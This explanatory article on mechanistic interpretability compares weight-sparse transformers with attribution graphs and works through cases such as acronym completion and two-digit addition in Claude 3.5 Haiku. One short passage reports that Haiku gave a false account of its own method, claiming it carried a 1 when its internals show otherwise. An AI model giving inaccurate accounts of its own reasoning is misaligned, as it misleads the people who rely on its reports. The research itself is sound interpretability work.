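# Weight-sparse transformers and attribution graphs: two ways to find small circuits in language models

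## Circuits, superposition and what makes an explanation faithful

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a trained network's weights and the numbers it computes as it runs, and try to describe the procedure it carries out. For language models, this description is usually a circuit, which is a set of internal parts and the connections between them that together produce one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark or completing an acronym.

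Two methods for finding circuits in language models appeared in 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of each already trained model with a more readable stand-in, then drew an "attribution graph" of how one answer came about. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new models in which almost every weight is zero, which leaves few connections to interpret. Both methods produce diagrams that a person can follow, but it is harder to tell whether the diagrams describe what an ordinary language model does.

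### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The dominant design, the transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then runs a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers added, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. This makes it possible to ask how much one part contributed.

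One of the two kinds of component in a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

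Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, then turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head averages the values using those shares, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream. Interpretability researchers call the queries and keys, which determine how much the head draws from each position, the QK circuit. They call the values and output matrix, which determine what information it copies, the OV circuit. A method can explain one of these circuits without explaining the other.

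Gao and colleagues trained models to complete Python code, and one task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it, as in `print("hello`. In the model they examined, an early MLP layer has one neuron that is positive on an opening quote of either type, and another that is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which raises the probability of the matching closing quote. The head needs both neurons because the key only directs attention to the opening quote, while the value supplies its type.

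### Why single neurons are hard to read

Those two neurons are unusually easy to interpret. In a dense model, an ordinary transformer with nearly all weights nonzero, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks that squeeze a list of concepts x through a narrow layer, h = Wx, and are trained to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

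A model with only two units could represent five concepts as arrows of length one in the plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Their coordinates are roughly (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first unit is positive for concepts 1, 2 and 5 and negative for the others, so that unit alone doesn't identify a concept. The two units together still carry the information. If only concept 1 is present, the dot products of the stored vector with the five arrows are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only concept 1, at 0.69.

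The scheme can fail when two concepts are present at once. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add up to (0.19, 0.59), and the five readings become 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the same subtraction, only concept 2 remains, at 0.31, although it was absent and concepts 1 and 3 were present. This error is called interference, and it is tolerable only if such coincidences are rare. Elhage and colleagues found that when all five concepts were active most of the time, their network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. It began to store more as the concepts became active less often.

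Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every concept. Both methods nevertheless treat superposition as the main obstacle. Weight-sparse training is meant to keep it from forming, while attribution graphs are meant to undo it after training.

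### From describing activations to imitating computation

If concepts lie along directions that cut across many neurons, a sparse autoencoder can look for those directions. It is a second, much wider network that takes a vector of activations x from the model, computes z = ReLU(Ex + b), and rebuilds the vector as Dz + c. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of z, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry is a feature, a learned unit that is rarely active and is meant to stand for one concept. Features may not always do this, since Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features.

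Even a good set of features leaves the MLP itself unexplained. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames that sits before an MLP and helps to activate another feature after it. A researcher can measure this effect on one prompt. But the path between the two features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays off on some prompts where the Polish feature is active.

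Their answer was the transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has few features active at a time, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a number that is the same for every prompt. That number is the dot product of the vector the earlier feature writes and the vector the later one reads. The change of training target did not seem to make features harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers.

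Transcoders can mislead in a way that sparse autoencoders do not, according to *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a note by one of the researchers behind attribution graphs. A sparse autoencoder only re-describes a vector that the model has already produced, so a description that explains the vector may be clumsy but will not mislead anyone about what the vector contains. A transcoder replaces a step of computation, and many computations produce the same outputs from the same inputs, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. A transcoder could therefore have readable features and a small error on ordinary text, yet reach its outputs by a route that the MLP never takes. The two might then give different outputs on unusual text, where an explanation would be most useful. Olah adds that this risk is limited because each transcoder must match the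 true output of its own layer, and algorithms that have to agree after every step have less room to differ than algorithms that agree only at the end.

### Kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" can refer to several properties, and the two methods rely on different ones. In a weight-sparse transformer, most connections have a weight of exactly zero whatever the input, and the weight L0 is the number of nonzero weights. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others, so weight sparsity should work against superposition.

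Activation sparsity means that only a few units are nonzero on any one token, and the next token may use quite different ones. The activation L0 is the number of units active on one token. Transcoders have sparse activations, although their weights need not be sparse. Ameisen and colleagues use dictionaries of 300,000 to 30 million features, of which on the order of a hundred are active at a token position. Gao and colleagues also make the activations in their weight-sparse models mildly sparse, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

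Mixture-of-experts models, a common way to reduce the compute that large models need, are sparse in another sense. They contain many alternative MLP blocks and send each token through only a few of them. But nearly every weight inside a block is nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count these models as dense.

### What a circuit has to pass

The parts of a circuit also differ between the two methods. In an attribution graph, the nodes are mainly features active on one prompt, and an edge gives the effect of one node on another for that prompt. For Gao and colleagues, a node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a read or write of a single channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight, and the circuit has to work for every prompt of a task. A plausible diagram is easy to produce with either method, so researchers have settled on a handful of tests for faithfulness.

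A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is disabled. Barez and colleagues write both as ratios. Sufficiency is performance with only the circuit working, divided by the intact model's performance. Necessity is one minus the corresponding ratio with the circuit removed. Suppose a model closes 98 of 100 strings correctly, 93 with the circuit alone, and 50 without the circuit. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and necessity 0.49. Guessing between the two quotation marks would also get about 50 right, so a necessity of 0.49 here means that removing the circuit reduced performance to chance. These scores therefore need a baseline, and Barez and colleagues recommend disabling random sets of parts of the same size for comparison. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient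 all at once, since models often have redundant routes to the same answer.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the model actually takes, rather than other steps that would give the same result. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by perturbing a feature in their replacement model and the same direction in the original model, then checking whether the effects agree. Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity because a needlessly complicated explanation takes more effort to understand, whereas an unfaithful one is false.

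Predicting a model's behavior on unseen inputs tests the human interpretation of a circuit as well as the circuit itself. An explanation that yields no such predictions is hard to distinguish from a description of behavior already observed. The account of the quote-closing head does yield predictions for cases that weren't used to find it. For example, the head's key neuron responds to any opening quote, so if an earlier string in the same file opened with the other kind of quote, the head should divide its attention between the two. The answer should then become less certain, unless another part of the model compensates.

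### Ways of switching a part off

Whether a circuit counts as sufficient or necessary can depend on what "disabled" means. Suppose a quote-type neuron outputs about 5 after a double quote and about 1 after a single quote, the two types are equally common, and later layers treat anything above 3 as a double quote.

- Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. The model has never met so low a value there, and later layers treat it as a single quote. Every single-quoted prompt comes out right and every double-quoted one wrong, merely because single quotes happened to get the lower number.
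- Mean ablation fixes the neuron at its average, 3. The value now carries no information about the prompt and favours neither answer, though it is also a value that no real prompt produces.
- Resampling ablation inserts the neuron's value from a different prompt chosen at random, so about 5 or about 1. The values are realistic, and only their link to the current prompt is gone.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends resampling into a test of a whole hypothesis. Any claim about a circuit implies that certain swaps should be harmless. Suppose the hypothesis is that the neuron carries only the quote type, and that a second neuron, active on variable names, has no effect. Then on a double-quoted prompt, it should be harmless to replace the first neuron's value with its value from any other double-quoted prompt, perhaps 5.4 in place of 4.7, and the second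 neuron's value with its value from any prompt at all. The procedure makes every permitted swap, working back from the output to the input with fresh random prompts, and measures how well the model performs. A drop in performance means that the hypothesis left something out, either because the first neuron's exact value mattered or because the second neuron had an effect. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because, as Redwood Research acknowledges, the test checks only which inputs a part treats as alike, and some wrong hypotheses will pass.

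Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, with averages taken over all the training text. Redwood Research objects that such averages push the model into states it never enters and remove variation that it normally has to handle. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states should make a circuit perform worse far more often than better, and that they also check whether the circuit is necessary. They add that a popular alternative, swapping activations between two matched prompts, misses any part that does the same job in both. For example, if both prompts use the same variable name, the parts that copy the name appear to do nothing.

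The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a necessity check shows only that the parts matter. It doesn't show whether they would suffice while all the other neurons vary as usual, and freezing those neurons at their averages removes that variation. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and that in early trials even randomly replacing the supposedly irrelevant parts was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

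### Two gaps for each method

A major advantage of attribution graphs is that they start from an ordinary dense model. The first gap is between that model and the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the MLP layers. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model and add an error term for whatever the transcoders missed. The resulting "local replacement model" matches the original's outputs exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two share a mechanism. Because attention is frozen, a graph for the quote example could trace the quote type from the opening token to the last one but could not explain why the head attended to the opening token.

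The second gap is between the full graph and a researcher's summary of it, which can be misleading even when the graph is faithful. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then groups similar features, names the groups and picks out the paths that seem to matter.

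The circuit diagram of a weight-sparse model shows the model's own weights, so the explanation doesn't rely on a replacement model. Pruning the sparse model to a circuit introduces the first possible mismatch. It fixes everything outside the circuit at an average, and a circuit that works under those conditions may not be the one the whole model uses.

The other gap, between sparse and dense models, is wider. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, so the models people use will stay dense, and a complete account of a sparse model helps explain them only if both kinds learn similar procedures. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weaker version of that idea, that models trained on similar tasks converge on the same algorithms, from a stronger one, that they converge on the same internal representations. They find fair support for the weaker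 version and fragile support for the stronger. The weaker version might be enough for circuits to carry over from sparse models to dense ones, and Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the two share recurring circuit patterns.

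## How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues introduce attribution graphs with an example from an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. They gave the model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG" with 99.2% probability. The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym.

The completion is a single token. The model's tokenizer represents capitals with a special marker followed by lower-case letters, so in tokenized form the prompt ends in "n" and the answer is "dag". The model therefore has to produce all three letters at once, and the graph has to show how the initials of three separate words are combined into one token.

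### The cross-layer transcoder

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to replace the model's MLP layers. The CLT is trained once and then used for every prompt. It has 17 layers, one for each MLP layer in the model, whose first layer has no MLP. The largest version had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens.

A feature in layer k reads the residual stream just before that layer's MLP. If x(k) is the stream at one token position, the activations of all the features in layer k are

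a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

The encoder matrix E(k) has one row per feature, and the dot product of that row with x(k) is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, which removes small positive values that an ordinary ReLU would keep.

Each feature then has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. The CLT's estimate of y(k), the true output of the MLP in layer k, adds up what the features of all layers so far write there:

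ŷ(k) = D(1→k) a(1) + D(2→k) a(2) + … + D(k→k) a(k)

The columns of D(j→k) are the vectors that features in layer j write to layer k. A feature in the first CLT layer has 17 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, so the average is nine. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder has only one decoder vector.

The extra decoders exist because several layers of a model often strengthen the same signal. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced it to features in layer 1. The shorter chain is much easier to read, but it may leave out steps the model performs.

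Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σₖ ‖ŷ(k) − y(k)‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ(k)‖ · aᵢ(k))

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimated and the true MLP output, added up over the layers. The sparsity loss adds up a penalty for every feature i in every layer k, where aᵢ(k) is the feature's activation and ‖dᵢ(k)‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. The researchers choose the constants λ and c in advance. The first sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy, and the second sets how soon the penalty levels off.

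The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and gradually flattens. It is about 0.46 at 0.5, 0.96 at 2 and 0.999 at 4, so doubling the activation of a feature that is already strongly active barely raises the penalty. The penalty therefore depends mostly on whether a feature is active. It includes the decoder length because, as the blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* explains, training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the decoders to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the output.

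Neither loss rewards the CLT for having few connections between features or for reaching its outputs by the same steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they ultimately want these properties but don't train for them.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with each MLP layer's output replaced by the CLT's estimate. Attention works as usual. The CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model each layer's input includes errors from earlier layers, and these errors compound. The replacement model's top prediction matches the original's on only about half of a set of test prompts, so it isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer.

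For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a version that matches the original model more closely, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. They keep the CLT in place of the MLP layers, but at every token position and layer they add an error term, equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate. If the first two numbers of the true output at "Digital" in some layer were 0.8 and −0.2, and those of the estimate were 0.7 and 0.1, the error term would start with 0.1 and −0.3. Finally, they fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the divisors that the model uses to rescale the stream between layers.

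The match with the original is then exact, but only for this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to one input. If "Digital" became "Global", the old error terms would no longer be the right corrections. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

The frozen values also make the interactions between features linear. A transformer has nonlinear steps in its MLP neurons, in the softmax that turns attention scores into shares, and in the rescaling. The CLT has replaced the neurons, and the shares and divisors are now constants. An attention head, for example, just multiplies each value by a fixed share and adds up the results. The only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU inside each feature. Doubling an early feature's activation would therefore double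 its direct contribution (along routes that pass through no other feature) to a later feature's pre-activation.

Linearity matters because it gives each contribution a definite size. If a result is 3 + 2, the parts contributed 3 and 2. If it is 3 × 2, setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their setup doesn't remove this difficulty. It moves some of it into multi-step paths in the graph, which a researcher can follow, and some into the frozen attention patterns. Some may also be hidden in the CLT, if it has learned a linear shortcut for something the MLP computes in a more complicated way.

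### Edges as sums of paths

An edge from a source feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is its effect on the target per unit of activation. That effect is a sum over all the linear routes between the two:

w(s→t) = Σₗ e(t) · P(l) d(s, l)

The sum runs over every layer l from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. The vector d(s, l) is what the source writes to layer l, and e(t) is the target's encoder vector. The matrix P(l) maps d(s, l) to the place where the target reads it. P(l) is a sum with one term for every possible path through the residual stream and the attention heads. Staying in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while passing through a head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the head's attention weight on the position the vector comes from.

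When both features are at the same token and no attention head intervenes, this is the product that Dunefsky and colleagues derived, and it is the same on every prompt apart from the rescaling. But the strength of a route through attention depends on which tokens the heads attended to on this prompt, so an edge between two tokens may not hold on another prompt.

An invented example shows how the edges add up. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and there is no rescaling. The target is a "say D_" feature, which promotes answers starting with D. It is in layer 3 at the last token, and its encoder vector is (1, 0.5). The source is a "digital" feature in layer 1 at the token "Digital", with an activation of 4. For each unit of activation, it writes (0.5, 0) to layer 1 and (0.3, 0.4) to layer 2, or (0.8, 0.4) in total.

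One attention head in layer 3 gives "Digital" a share of 0.6 and, for simplicity, copies the vector without changing it. The dot product of (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0.5) is 1, and multiplying by the share gives w = 0.6. The edge from the "digital" feature is therefore 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Suppose that three other edges reach the target:

| Source | Edge into "say D_" |
|---|---|
| "digital" feature at "Digital" | +2.4 |
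| "in an acronym" feature at the last token | +1.0 |
| error term at the last token | +0.2 |
| embedding of the last token | −0.3 |
| Pre-activation (sum) | 3.3 |

If the feature's JumpReLU threshold is 1, its activation is 3.3, and the edges account for all of it. *One Nonlinearity Left* confirms the identity on a toy CLT with 8 layers and no attention, where the sum of the incoming edges matched every pre-activation to within rounding error.

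The edges account exactly for what happened on the prompt, but because of the threshold, they don't by themselves predict the effect of a change. Without the "digital" feature, the pre-activation would fall to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop by the full 3.3 rather than by 2.4.

For each target, a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, calculates the weights of all incoming edges without listing the paths one by one. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. Anthropic (2025) released the procedure in May 2025 as an open-source library for models with public weights. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs.

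### Nodes and pruning

The graph for a prompt contains four types of node:

- Output nodes are the candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include as many as they need to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. For the acronym, "dag" is enough.
- Feature nodes are active CLT features, each at one token position. A feature that is active on two tokens has two nodes.
- Embedding nodes are the tokens of the prompt.
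- Error nodes are the error terms.

Embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges. The computation starts at the embeddings, so they have no earlier inputs. An error node represents something that the MLP computed from earlier information but the CLT did not capture, so the graph cannot trace it back any further.

A pruning algorithm then selects the nodes that matter to the answer. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to one. Each edge then represents a share of the target node's total input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives that path's contribution to the answer. If a "digital" feature supplied 0.5 of the input to "say D_", and "say D_" supplied 0.4 of the input to the answer, that path would count for 0.2.

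The influence of a node on the answer is the sum over all such paths. If A is the matrix of shares, then A + A² + A³ + … gives the influence of every node on every other, where the nth power covers paths of n steps. The series ends because edges only run forward through the model. The algorithm adds nodes in order of influence until they account for a chosen fraction of the total, then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. At the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes. Because of the absolute values, a node that works against the answer ranks as high as one that supports it equally strongly.

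### Labels and supernodes

Researchers then label each feature, largely by hand, after looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. Features near the input and the output tend to be the easiest to label. One is active on "digital" and related words such as "digitize". Another, labeled "say dag", is active on many different tokens, but the text that follows is always "dag", as in "Aquadag", a coating material, and "Riksdag", the Swedish parliament. The features in between are harder to label, and Ameisen and colleagues only tentatively labeled one of them as suppressing acronyms.

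Several features often play the same role. For example, three features are active on the token "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, all that matters is that the word begins with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group such features into a supernode, which they treat as a single unit. To calculate the edge between two supernodes, they add up the inputs that each member of the second receives from all members of the first, then average these totals over the second group. The average gives more weight to members that receive more of their input from outside their own group.

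Researchers group nodes according to the claim they want to make. Nodes in a group should generally support one another and push later nodes in the same direction, but they may share only a context, an effect on the output, or a set of connections. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. They grouped nodes by hand, so two careful researchers could draw different diagrams from the same graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

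### The three paths to "DAG"

In the simplified diagram of the acronym graph, features for "Digital" promote "say D_", features for "Analytics" promote "say _A", and features for "Group" promote "say _G", where the underscores stand for other letters. The "say D_" and "say _A" groups feed a "say DA_" group, and all of these feed "say DAG", which raises the probability of the answer. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the last token, where later MLP layers amplify it. The groups also have direct edges to the answer, so some of the information skips the intermediate steps.

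Other features are active either inside an acronym or on an N that begins one, and both kinds support the answer. The word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph cannot show.

The individual edges agree with this account, but they are more complicated. As the diagram suggests, the largest positive inputs to one "say dag" feature in layer 16 come from features for "say D_" (0.068), "say _A" (0.065), "say DA_" (0.058) and "say _G" (0.049). Error nodes contribute only slightly less, at 0.040 and 0.036. The input largest in magnitude is negative (−0.153) and comes from a feature for "n" at the start of a word. The simplified diagram omits this feature because it belongs to none of the named groups.

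### Constrained patching

The edges describe the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing features in the original model. They first run the model normally and record the output of every MLP layer. Then they choose a last layer for the intervention and run the model again, replacing each MLP output up to and including that layer with the recorded output plus a change along the feature's decoder vector. Later MLP layers compute as usual. They call this constrained patching, because the intervention can't cause further changes in MLP outputs up to the chosen layer.

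Ameisen and colleagues usually change a feature by multiplying its activation by −1. A feature with an activation of 4 normally adds 4 times its decoder vector, and after the change it subtracts 4 times that vector. This change is twice as large as setting the activation to zero, which they found was often too weak to alter the output noticeably, probably because the selected features capture only part of the mechanism.

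Adding the change at every layer while the model runs could count its effect twice. A CLT feature may write to layers 2 and 3 when, in the original model, the output of layer 2 caused the output of layer 3. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and adding the feature's decoder vector for layer 3 would repeat the effect. Fixing the MLP outputs in advance prevents this, but the result then depends on where the intervention ends. For example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and later, so suppressing them works best if the intervention stops before those layers. A longer range would fix the outputs of the layers that should respond.

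A direct edge in the graph is almost bound to reappear in the experiment, because the intervention changes the stream along the source's decoder vectors, the target reads the stream along its encoder vector, and the attention patterns are again fixed at their recorded values. If the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will reduce B almost regardless of how the model works. The informative result is whether C and the word's probability also fall.

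### What happened when the groups were suppressed

Suppressing the "Group" features reduced the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. All three contain "DA" but no G, which is consistent with separate paths for separate words. Suppressing each word's features also weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

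But "ADA" puts the letters in the wrong place, since the acronym would then read "NADA". This is probably because the "say DA_" group doesn't only promote tokens that start with "DA". One of its features promotes "ada" and "da" more than any other tokens, and "dag" ranks only tenth. When nothing favours a final G, that preference could decide the answer. The experiment supports the three paths, but it also suggests that the labels describe the features only roughly.

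The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker than the evidence for the words. Multiplying "say _A" or "say DA_" by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the groups, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. They also point out that "say _A" affects the answer mainly through "say DA_". Multiplying "say _A" by −5 did affect the answer, but this pushes the feature far outside its normal range, so the result is better evidence that the model can use this step than that it relied on it here. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that suppressed the answer most, so the effects they report are the largest they found.

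## What attribution graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The acronym example came from a small research model, but most of Anthropic's case studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024 and was the company's lightweight production model when the work appeared. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied it using a CLT with 30 million features. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they are evidence that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but not of how common those mechanisms are.

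### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a convenient test because there are only 10,000 problems of the form a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99, so researchers can describe how each feature responds to every one. Ameisen and colleagues ran all of them in the format `calc: 36+59=` and plotted each feature's activation on the "=" token, with a on one axis and b on the other. A feature that tracks the sum produces diagonal lines, while one that tracks the last digits produces a regular grid.

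The graph for 36 + 59 splits into parallel paths, one of which works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" are active on the two numbers, and attention carries their information to the "=" token. There it activates a feature labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature because it acts like one entry in a memorised addition table. This feature then activates features for "sum ends in 5".

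Two other paths estimate the size of the sum, one with low precision and one with moderate precision. On the low-precision path, a feature for "add something near 57" feeds a lookup-table feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". That feature activates a feature for "sum near 92".

The model needs both kinds of information, because an estimate of 92 doesn't determine the last digit and "ends in 5" fits 85 and 105 as well as 95. Both signals add to the scores of the possible answers, and 95 scores highest because it is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. Features for "sum ends in 95" also receive both signals and raise that score further. Unlike a person adding on paper, the model never carries a 1, because the size estimate already covers the tens digit. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

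### Why the model needs lookup tables

It would seem simpler for one feature to read both numbers and respond to their sum, but a single step cannot do this. A feature's pre-activation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

pre(1 + 4) + pre(2 + 3) = pre(1 + 3) + pre(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a "sum is 5" feature had a pre-activation of 2 on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. The left side would be 4, so at least one of the problems on the right would have a pre-activation of 2 or more. The feature would then also be active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, and neither of those sums is 5.

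A lookup-table feature avoids the problem because swapping the second numbers of two sums that fit its pattern gives two sums that also fit. For example, 36 + 59 and 46 + 69 both fit the pattern "_6 + _9", and so do 36 + 69 and 46 + 59. A later feature can then take input from all the lookup-table features that share a result. In Haiku, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and others. The constraint applies to ordinary neurons as well as to CLT features, so the original model also needs some intermediate step, although not necessarily this one.

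### Disabling one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations of one group of features at a time by −1. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number weakened everything on the last-digit path, including "sum ends in 95", but left "sum near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the reverse.

With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had been counted twice. With the "ends in 9" features suppressed, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same pattern would predict from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns, and the graph doesn't explain why the other digit should replace a missing one. Still, both wrong answers are close to 92, as we would expect if the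 size estimate survived while the last digit was lost. The experiments are good evidence that the two kinds of information travel separately, but they don't show what determines the last digit when its path fails.

A more specific test used text with no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature was active just before that year. When they replaced "_6 + _9" with a feature of their choosing, "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. The graph did not show how the model recognised that a citation calls for addition.

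Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues also supports the general picture. They described a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic in language models, with similar rules for size and for remainders. A CLT could not have introduced those rules, because they studied the models' neurons directly. But Kantamneni and Tegmark, starting from how models represent numbers, described much the same computation as several periodic signals that reinforce one another at the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation.

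Haiku's explanation of its method was wrong. When asked how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup-table and size features in the graph for that conversation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its method of adding separately.

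### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph in Lindsey and colleagues contains both a two-step route, which works out the state first, and a memorised link between the two cities. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates a group of "say a capital" features. Both groups feed into "say Austin".

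Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. Lindsey and colleagues relied most on these changes in the output as evidence, because their intervention method guarantees some of the effects on features. They also chose the labels and groups before running the experiments, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

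For a stronger test, the researchers built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt mentions neither California nor Sacramento, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so later parts of the model must be using the California features to determine which capital to name.

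The swap does not show how much the ordinary answer depends on the two-step route, because the shortcut was also present and a strong enough intervention could override it. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a larger injection, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into this circuit.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

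Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one token at a time, they expected the model to choose a word that fit the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

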